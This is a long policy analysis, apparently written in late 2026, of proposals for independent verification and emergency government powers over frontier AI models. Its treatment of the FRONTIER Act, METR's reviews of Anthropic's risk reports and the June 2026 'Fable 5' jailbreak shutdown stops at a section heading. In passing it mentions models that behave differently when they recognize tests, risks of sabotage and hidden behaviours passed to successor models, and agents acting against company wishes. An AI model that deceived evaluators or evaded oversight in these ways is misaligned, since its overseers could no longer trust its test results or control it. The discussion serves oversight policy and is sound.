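Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. AI developers also use several layers of protection, but the layers may not fail independently. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. If the attacks that get past one safeguard also get past the other two, one in ten gets through. For software, aviation regulators require more rigorous development and checking of more critical programs instead of relying on failure rates, because nobody knows how to calculate the probability of an undiscovered design error.

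Testing can support only modest claims about safety. If 3,000 attempts to defeat a safeguard all fail, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar attempts would succeed. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a billion would succeed, about 3 billion attempts would all have to fail, and a real attacker may still try something unlike any of them.

Researchers have begun to estimate the risks from AI by asking experts. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.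 With strong safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median expert's estimate fell to 0.4%.

At $13 million a life, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $1.3 trillion. The increase of 1.2 percentage points would therefore add about $16 billion a year in expected losses, and the safeguards would prevent most of that. These figures are useful for comparing policies, but they are opinions about AI in general and do not measure any one model. Most of the experts also expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but further testing in 2025 found that a model had already reached it.

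Cyberattacks offer more data. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divided nine kinds of attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. They ran many simulations to show how uncertain the totals were. Engineers study reactors in a similar way, but many of the inputs in the study were judgments by experts, or by language models standing in for experts.

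A developer could also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure the effort needed to defeat its safeguards, estimate how many attackers that effort would deter, and keep updating the result after release. A regulator could then see which assumption mattered most and challenge it. But no one can judge whether the argument succeeds until someone decides what "safe enough" means.

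Safety cases are harder to make for loss of control, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that this was becoming more common. If a model could tell it was being tested, even a thousand tests without an escape are weak evidence that it wouldn't escape outside of them.

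A limit as precise as aviation's is therefore not yet possible. Congress could still set a goal for the whole industry, as the NRC did for reactors, and require developers to plan for the highest credible estimate of risk. If credible estimates of a model's yearly risk of causing an epidemic ran from 0.1% to 1%, as in the last two rows of the table, the developer would have to plan for 1%. It would then have to add safeguards or produce better evidence that the risk was lower.

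## Who would check the developers' work?

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens. An auditor can check the developer's records to see whether the filter was running in every product. Someone with more scientific judgment has to decide whether the filter and the developer's other safeguards are enough. A tester can try to get past the filter. A developer can do well on one of these checks and badly on another, for example if the filter runs everywhere but misses questions in Swahili.

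The FRONTIER Act provides for a yearly compliance audit of large developers and for an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge the precautions of very large ones. It doesn't require the auditor or the IVO to test a model. Each IVO would propose its own methods, and it could rely on the developer's test results unless the Under Secretary made independent testing a minimum requirement.

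### The FRONTIER Act's verification cycle

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an organization applying to become an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan setting out its benchmarks, methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the Act's standard. An IVO would lose its license if, among other things, new technology made its methods obsolete, which could happen within a year in this field.

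A developer would have to give a licensed IVO access to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO's report would have to describe any significant limit on what the IVO could examine. The developer could restrict the yearly compliance auditor more, by making the auditor read documents on company premises and limiting note-taking.

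Suppose an IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary on March 1. The developer must respond to the recommended corrections by March 15, and the IVO must give its opinion on that response by March 22. By March 31, the developer must forward the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. The next report is due within six months, though the IVO can report more often.

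A developer could switch on a filter in two weeks but could not rebuild a security system, so the IVO would often have to judge the developer's promises. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the developer had kept them. Otherwise, the IVO might not report on those promises again until September.

The IVO must act on some problems before its next report. If new information shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report, and the developer and the IVO then have seven days each to respond. If the IVO determines that a model does not meet the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

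The 72 hours begin when the IVO makes its determination. An IVO could spend three weeks confirming an alarming test result and still report on time. The bill is stricter about developers' incident reports, for which the reporting period starts once the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Congress could use the same trigger for IVOs.

### Protection from lawsuits

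If an IVO carelessly overlooked a flaw and the model later helped terrorists kill 500 people, the victims' families could not sue the IVO for its carelessness. The bill gives IVOs immunity from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed while licensed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

The sponsors took their definition of willful misconduct from the law that protects vaccine makers and others during public health emergencies. The families would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification and disregarded an obvious and very great risk. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules could not be liable. Property owners could not sue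 over a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of equipment but injured nobody, whatever the IVO had done.

Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable because an IVO might earn a few million dollars from a contract and then face claims for billions, which no insurer is likely to cover. Without immunity, perhaps few qualified groups would apply for a license. An IVO that feared lawsuits might also criticize every model to protect itself, so officials would learn little from its reports.

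But liability gives a checker a reason to be careful, which is especially useful when the company it checks is also its client. Investors can sue accountants who certify false accounts in a securities filing, and accountants still compete for that work, although their possible losses are smaller and easier to insure than an IVO's. The bill's immunity also covers recklessness. An IVO that copied a developer's results without reading them might lose its license, but it would owe the victims nothing unless they could prove it meant to do wrong. The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings but sets no fine for doing so.

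Congress could shield independent verification organizations (IVOs) from all liability for honest mistakes but hold them liable for recklessness, up to a fixed amount that insurers would cover. This would probably attract nearly as many applicants as full immunity, since a careful organization has little need for immunity for recklessness.

### Private assessors, public reviews or government testers

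OpenAI proposes supplementing CAISI's pre-release tests with private checks. An auditor would review each large developer's compliance once a year. CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine what a test of a finished model can miss, such as a developer's security, its internal use of highly capable models and how far AI is speeding up its research. Developers would supply measurements of that speed-up, and the assessors would evaluate them using CAISI's methods. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that CAISI would develop those methods with the developers, who would therefore help decide what counts as dangerous.

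Anthropic wants evaluators to publish their reviews. An evaluator would receive the company's unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The published review would include any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticize the company freely, even for its conduct during the review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would instead get a summary from the developer and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

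Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. The FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose its IVO, and since IVOs would have different methods, a developer could pick the one whose methods were most likely to favor it.

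The Institute for Security and Technology questions why private organizations should do this work. It compares the idea to FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, which uses private assessors because there are too many services for the government to check itself. There are only about five leading AI developers, so the government could assess them itself. It might be able to start sooner because it would not have to wait for a new industry to form. It would not depend on the developers for fees, and its testers could work closely with classified information about weapons. The institute accepts that the workload may grow and that a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable.

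Government testers would be independent of the companies but not of the President. After the export-control letter of June 2026, a developer might fear that a frank answer to a tester would lead to a ban. An administration might also want a good result for a company it favored. Private reviewers who publish their findings give Congress and the public something to compare with the official results, which is a reason to keep some of them even if the government does most of the testing.

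| Plan | Who checks that the company followed its plan? | Who judges whether its precautions are adequate? | Who tests the model? | Who chooses the private checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditor, yearly | Licensed IVO, at least every six months | No required outside test | Developer |
| OpenAI | Private auditor, yearly | CAISI, which recommends safeguards | CAISI, before release | Developer chooses the auditor; unspecified for assessors |
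| Anthropic | Company certifies its own compliance yearly | Independent evaluator, in a public review | Developer, with an evaluator also examining the model | Developer, or random assignment in high-stakes cases |

### When the company pays its own checker

The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's fee depend on the results. It has no such rule for IVOs' fees and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulation. Even a checker paid a fixed fee has some reason to please the client, because the client decides whether to hire it again. There are only about five very large developers, so an IVO that lost one as a client would lose at least a fifth of its assessment work, and probably more.

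The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, run with the regulator, which randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new auditing rules and left the others under the old ones.

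In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator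 punished the worst violations most severely and could now identify them.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements would achieve alone. But because they assigned factories to the two groups at random, the large fall in false reports is strong evidence that the old arrangement had corrupted the audits.

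Congress could apply the same ideas to IVOs. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration. A larger fee could go into a fund that pays the IVOs, and the Under Secretary could randomly assign an IVO to each developer and change the assignments every few years. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. These assessments could work like Gujarat's repeat measurements if the Under Secretary ordered them regularly and gave them to a different IVO.

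However, repeat checks would be less conclusive for AI. Two accurate readings from the same chimney should be similar, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A second IVO could most easily check specific facts, such as whether the company ran a particular test and how the model scored. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of IVOs. With only two, each developer would have an even chance of getting the one it preferred.

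### What outside reviewers have found

METR has come closest to doing an IVO's job. In 2026 it repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's own models. It is funded by donations and accepts access to models, and free use of them, from the companies it studies.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gave a fairly favorable assessment of Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

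METR's (2026) May review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. A survey of employees was too small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report. A compliance audit might have missed this problem, because a company can produce every report it promised and still reason badly.

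Anthropic's next risk report, in August, shows why a reviewer needs to see the private version. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version also put the central estimate just below two, but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

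METR published that review on November 5 with a much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For the study, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for more than eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, so METR's findings may have had little influence on the decision.

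The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since the evidence concerned ways to speed up AI research, but the redactions mean that readers must trust METR's judgment. METR did secure the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them.

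It did not always have such good terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a company less willing to accept criticism could have used the veto, and the public might never have learned that a review existed.

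Under voluntary arrangements, a reviewer that accepts no money from a developer still depends on its goodwill, because the developer can refuse to cooperate next time. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this, because the developer could not refuse the IVO access and the IVO would send its report straight to the government.

Other companies have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of the danger that AI agents inside a company could act against its wishes. The study covered only one month and one kind of risk, so it was still much narrower than an IVO's assessment would be.

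### How many evaluators there are

Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and the Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about auditors. Perhaps a dozen private groups can seriously test a frontier model for at least one kind of catastrophic risk. Most are specialists, such as SecureBio in biology, Irregular in hacking and Apollo Research in deceptive behavior by models. Probably only two or three groups could attempt an IVO's whole job today. Large accounting firms could check compliance with a framework, but few have the scientific staff to judge whether the framework is adequate.

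The FRONTIER Act would make this shortage easier to manage by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it. The number of people needed may also be fairly small. METR's autumn study took about 27.5 person-weeks to examine one question at one company. If five developers each needed a study of that size for each of four kinds of risk twice a year, the 40 studies would take 1,100 person-weeks, which about 24 people could do working full-time. Even if a proper assessment took five times as much work, 120 people would be enough. This supports the institute's view that the government could do the work itself if it could hire the right people.

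Most of those people have worked at the companies they would be checking. The institute observes that few people outside the leading laboratories have the necessary expertise, so it is hard to keep staff from moving between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. If the Under Secretary interpreted "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" strictly, almost nobody might qualify for a license. A more practical rule would bar assessors from reviewing any company that had recently employed them or in which they owned shares. Anthropic suggests a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with a developer.

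The shortage could also delay the bill's main safeguard. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. If nobody qualified, they would never have to hire one. Suppose the bill became law on July 1, 2027. The licensing rules would be due by the end of that year. If the first license followed six months later, developers would have until the middle of 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first reports might not arrive until the end of 2029. Anthropic's plan would require a developer to engage an evaluator within six months of enactment, without waiting for a licensing system.

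The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs and whether they could meet demand. These reports would alert Congress to a shortage but wouldn't relieve it. Congress could instead let government testers do the assessments until there were enough licensed IVOs, and require developers to cooperate with those testers from the start.

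## Who could stop a model?

Suppose a government tester finds, a week before release, that a new model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The developer disagrees and wants to release it anyway. OpenAI's blueprint would allow the release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce forbid it that day. Dario Amodei's November outline would let the government act earlier, during training.

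### How far each plan goes

OpenAI proposes eventually making CAISI's pre-release evaluation mandatory but leaving the decision to release with the developer, which would have to publish the findings and its response. This requirement would put some pressure on developers, since few companies would want to announce that the government thinks their product could help someone make a weapon. But a company losing ground to a rival might accept the embarrassment and release the model anyway.

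The evaluation would also have a deadline. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes three weeks and CAISI can run two at a time. If four companies submit models on the same day, CAISI will finish the last two on day 42, but their developers could release them on day 30. Such a backlog is plausible, given that CAISI has roughly 30 staff according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

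OpenAI's rule prevents the opposite failure, in which an understaffed agency keeps a model off the market by never finishing its test. Congress has faced the same choice over new medicines and chemicals. Under the blueprint, the public loses only information if CAISI misses a deadline, because CAISI couldn't have stopped the model. The same rule would be much more dangerous in a law that gave CAISI the power to block models. Congress could reduce that danger by pausing the deadline when a developer was slow to answer questions, or when an unfinished test had already produced an alarming result.

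The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, but only because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House "kill switch" bill would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), its triggers include loss of control, an AI's attempts to hide its abilities or evade shutdown, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. The bill would also require developers to build the technical means to shut down or slow their models. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so a company might be unable to carry out an order to suspend its model.

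Anthropic would not require an emergency. On its menu, an agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- Its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A company could therefore be barred from launching its next model for rushing its evaluator, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

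Anthropic's optional safeguards could also make this power narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. One would require the agency to sue for every remedy, though it might allow temporary orders for imminent risks, which would end unless a court upheld them. Another would bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk. The agency might then have to wait for the developer or its evaluator to agree, even if American intelligence learned that terrorists were using a model to plan an attack.

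Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe models that seems to require less than an imminent catastrophe. They were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Companies could challenge a block in court, and the model would stay off the market while they sued to lift it. If the government had to win a case before blocking a model, the company could sell it while the judge considered the case.

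Amodei's outline goes furthest because it covers both training and a company's internal use of finished models. During the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, testers could check whether a much stronger model might sabotage research or pass hidden behaviors to the successor it was about to help build.

A 90-day wait would delay the successor by less than 90 days, because research would continue with the older model. If the new model would double the speed of research, 90 days of work without it would equal 45 days of work with it, so the successor would arrive 45 days late. If it would make research ten times faster, the delay would be 81 days. The rule would therefore slow developers most when AI was speeding up their research most, which is when Amodei is most worried. The rule would be hard to enforce because an engineer can ask a model for help with code in seconds and an outsider would rarely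 notice. Evaluators stationed inside the companies, another part of the outline, would help.

| Plan | What the government could stop | What would allow it to act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing | CAISI could only recommend safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, deployment or internal use | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's menu | New releases and, in extreme cases, existing access | One of four violations |
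| Senate draft | Release | A judgment that the model is unsafe; details unsettled |
| Amodei's November outline | Risky training, and early use of a much stronger model to build its successor | Risk in training; the wait would apply to any much stronger model |

### A FRONTIER Act order, day by day

If the model that can help grow a virus were already on sale, the U.S. House text would let the Secretary serve a provisional order after only a "preliminary determination" that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip that step if the danger left no time. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

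| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer made its request on day 10 |
| 44 | In this example, the Secretary issues a final order, which replaces the provisional one |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed by now without a final order |
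| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer that requests a hearing earlier gets a decision earlier. If it requested one on day 1 and the Secretary decided on day 15, the provisional order would lapse on day 22 unless a final order had replaced it. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. However, the Secretary also decides the case, and may choose the official who runs the hearing.

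These deadlines favor the developer if the government is slow. The Secretary can't issue a final order while a hearing request is undecided, and can't repeat a provisional order without materially different facts. If the Commerce Department doesn't finish the hearing by day 45, a dangerous model could return to the market.

Each final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding. In the example, three renewals would keep the model off the market until day 404. The developer can at any time ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed.

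The Secretary could also restrict a model without banning it. An order might apply only to certain customers or uses, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. The developer of the virus model might be able to keep selling it if a filter blocked most biology questions. But the Secretary would not have to choose the mildest order that would work.

The bill's definition of an emergency may also be much broader than it sounds. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model that might plausibly cause an epidemic in five years arguably presents such a risk today. The emergency finding also doesn't consider benefits, so a model could pass the Act's benefit test and still qualify for an emergency order. A court might read "imminent" in its ordinary sense and require that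 the disaster itself be near, but Congress could write that requirement into the definition.

No court could review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, although a developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would normally stay in force during the case. The judge could overturn it if it was unlawful or "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the latter standard, judges check whether the official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and they don't overturn a decision just because they would have made a different one.

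A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might be able to afford the fine for a single violation. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for willful violations, up to 10 years in prison.

### Copies and published weights

A developer might try to get around an order by altering the model slightly and renaming it. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act extends an order, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, to any version made by changing the model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. The order also covers any model that the developer later trains in substantial part on the original's outputs.

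The rule on outputs applies only to models developed after the order, so it would not cover a smaller model that the company had already trained on the original model's answers. The Secretary might not be able to name the smaller model in an order either, because that power covers only frontier models and the smaller one might have taken far less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Models with published weights are harder to stop. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. Suppose 50,000 people downloaded a model's weights last month. The Secretary could order the developer to take down its own copy, but most of those people have no connection with the developer and could keep running theirs. Even a law that covered them would be hard to enforce, because a copy can be kept on a private computer in any country.

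With open-weight models, the government therefore has to act before publication. The FRONTIER Act gives it little warning, because developers can wait until they publish the weights to release their transparency reports. Congress could require developers to tell the Commerce Department a few weeks before publishing a frontier model's weights. That would delay open developers more than companies that sell access, but only open developers lose the ability to withdraw their models.

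### The June shutdown

The government has already taken a frontier model off the market once, without using any of these procedures. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, known as a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable and its sister model Mythos 5 voluntarily, and that he refused.

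Anthropic received the Commerce Department's export-control letter barring foreign nationals from both models at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It shut off access for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

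The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who had led White House AI policy, said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Outsiders couldn't check either account, because the government published neither its evidence nor its letter.

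The legal basis was also uncertain. The department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company it needs an export license and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers it far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

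On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government, arguing that no statute authorized the directive. A bipartisan group of House members asked the department for its legal authority, its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. White House officials at first demanded that Anthropic guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible.

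The government settled for less. On June 26 it let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls completely, ending an 18-day shutdown. By then, Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak.

### Whether the FRONTIER Act would have prevented it

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause would displace several older powers in such cases. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identified the export rules, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic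 Powers Act as promising ways to oversee frontier models without new legislation.

The clause depends on the government's reason for acting, so it might not have covered the June letter. If officials believed that the jailbreak could soon cause a catastrophic cyberattack, the letter would have been invalid. But the department could have cited concerns about foreign intelligence gathering, or about attacks too small to kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. When Lutnick later explained the decision to lift the controls, he cited the risk of diversion, an ordinary concern of export law.

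Anthropic could have argued in court that the real reason was fear of a catastrophe, since the clause applies even if that is only a substantial part of the reason. But the company would have had to show that officials feared a catastrophe while insisting that the fear was unfounded. The letter's lack of detail would have made the officials' fear harder to prove.

As drafted, the clause also gives officials an incentive to understate the danger. An official who says that a model may soon kill thousands of people must follow the Act's procedure, with its hearing and deadlines, while one who claims a smaller danger can use export law, which exempts most such decisions from the usual court review. Congress could fix this by extending the clause to any order that in practice takes a frontier model away from the American public because of what it can do. The government could still stop a company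 from shipping model weights to a hostile country.

The clause would have even less effect on informal pressure. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. Declaring such a request unenforceable would change nothing, because the company was already free to refuse. It probably agreed partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic.

If the clause had applied in June, Anthropic would have received a written description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and it could have demanded the evidence at a hearing. It might have had a chance to block the jailbreak before losing its customers. But it couldn't have asked a court to examine the evidence, because the episode would have fitted within the 45 days of a provisional order. Congress would have received a copy of the order, but the public might have learned no more than it did in June,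 because the Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

### The arguments over a power to block

The main argument for letting the government stop a model in advance is that some harms can't be undone. Anthropic calls the dangers covered by its plan "difficult to reverse", and a court can't recall a virus that has spread to 40 countries. Opponents can reply that most dangerous flaws in AI models are easier to fix. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patches, and that this is normal engineering rather than a national security crisis. That is a good reply for a minor flaw in a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it is much weaker if someone could use the flaw to start an epidemic before the patch arrives, or if the developer has published the weights.

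Supporters also doubt that the threat of punishment afterward would make developers careful enough, since no company could pay for a large epidemic. The best counterargument is that losing the company is already a strong deterrent, and that executives have their own reputations and freedom to protect. But a company that would be ruined either way has no financial reason to make the worst disaster smaller, and no penalty deters a developer that believes its model is safe, like the one in the opening example that thought the tester was wrong.

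Critics of blocking powers point to the benefits people lose while a model is unavailable. Legion told the court that losing Fable threatened its survival. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the shutdown hurt cybersecurity defenders, who had been using the models to find flaws. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage buyers to turn to other countries' products.

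These costs can be worth paying even when officials are probably wrong about the danger. A 45-day order against a model that provides $50 billion of benefits a year costs about $6.2 billion. If the danger is an epidemic with losses of $13 trillion, the order is worthwhile as long as its chance of preventing the epidemic is more than about 1 in 2,100. But this calculation assumes that people can't get the same help elsewhere. If rival models have the same flaw, as Anthropic said of the Fable jailbreak, stopping one model prevents very little harm. Officials should therefore test comparable models before they issue an order, or as soon as possible afterward.

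Milder remedies would also make mistakes less harmful. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes matching the response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring, a more serious weakness might require restricted access, and an acute threat would justify an emergency order. Officials would have 72 hours to check a specific claim before imposing a temporary order, and 30 days to justify the order in writing. They could move this quickly because they would have tested the model before its release.

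That proposal depends on a mandatory 30-day review of every new frontier model, and one objection is that this would cause delays. Rasser replies that the review would mostly run alongside tests that developers already do, and that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown. This is convincing if CAISI keeps to its schedule, but it might not, given that it has about 30 staff and a growing number of models to review.

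The risk of political abuse is the hardest objection to answer. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. These facts don't prove that the shutdown was retaliation, since officials may have sincerely feared the jailbreak. But an administration that did want to punish a company could use a law that lets one cabinet member stop a model on preliminary evidence.

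Rasser replies that the government already has this power in a worse form. In June, a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown with no published findings. A statute could at least require evidence and set time limits. This argument is persuasive only if the new procedure replaces the existing powers. The FRONTIER Act would replace them only when officials said they feared an imminent catastrophe.

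The Act also gives the company no access to a judge when it most needs one. Federal courts already handle emergencies through temporary restraining orders, which a judge can grant without hearing the other side but which normally expire within 14 days. Congress could set a similar limit here by letting the Secretary stop a model immediately but requiring a judge to review the evidence within two weeks. An order without good evidence would then end sooner than June's shutdown, which lasted 18 days.

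## Which agency would be in charge?

When the Commerce Department took Mythos and Fable off the market in June 2026, the government had an office, CAISI, that specialized in testing frontier models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier. But its findings had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which describes a contest among officials and business leaders who had influence with the president. The proposals differ on whether to strengthen CAISI, replace it or give its work to the security agencies.

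### CAISI today

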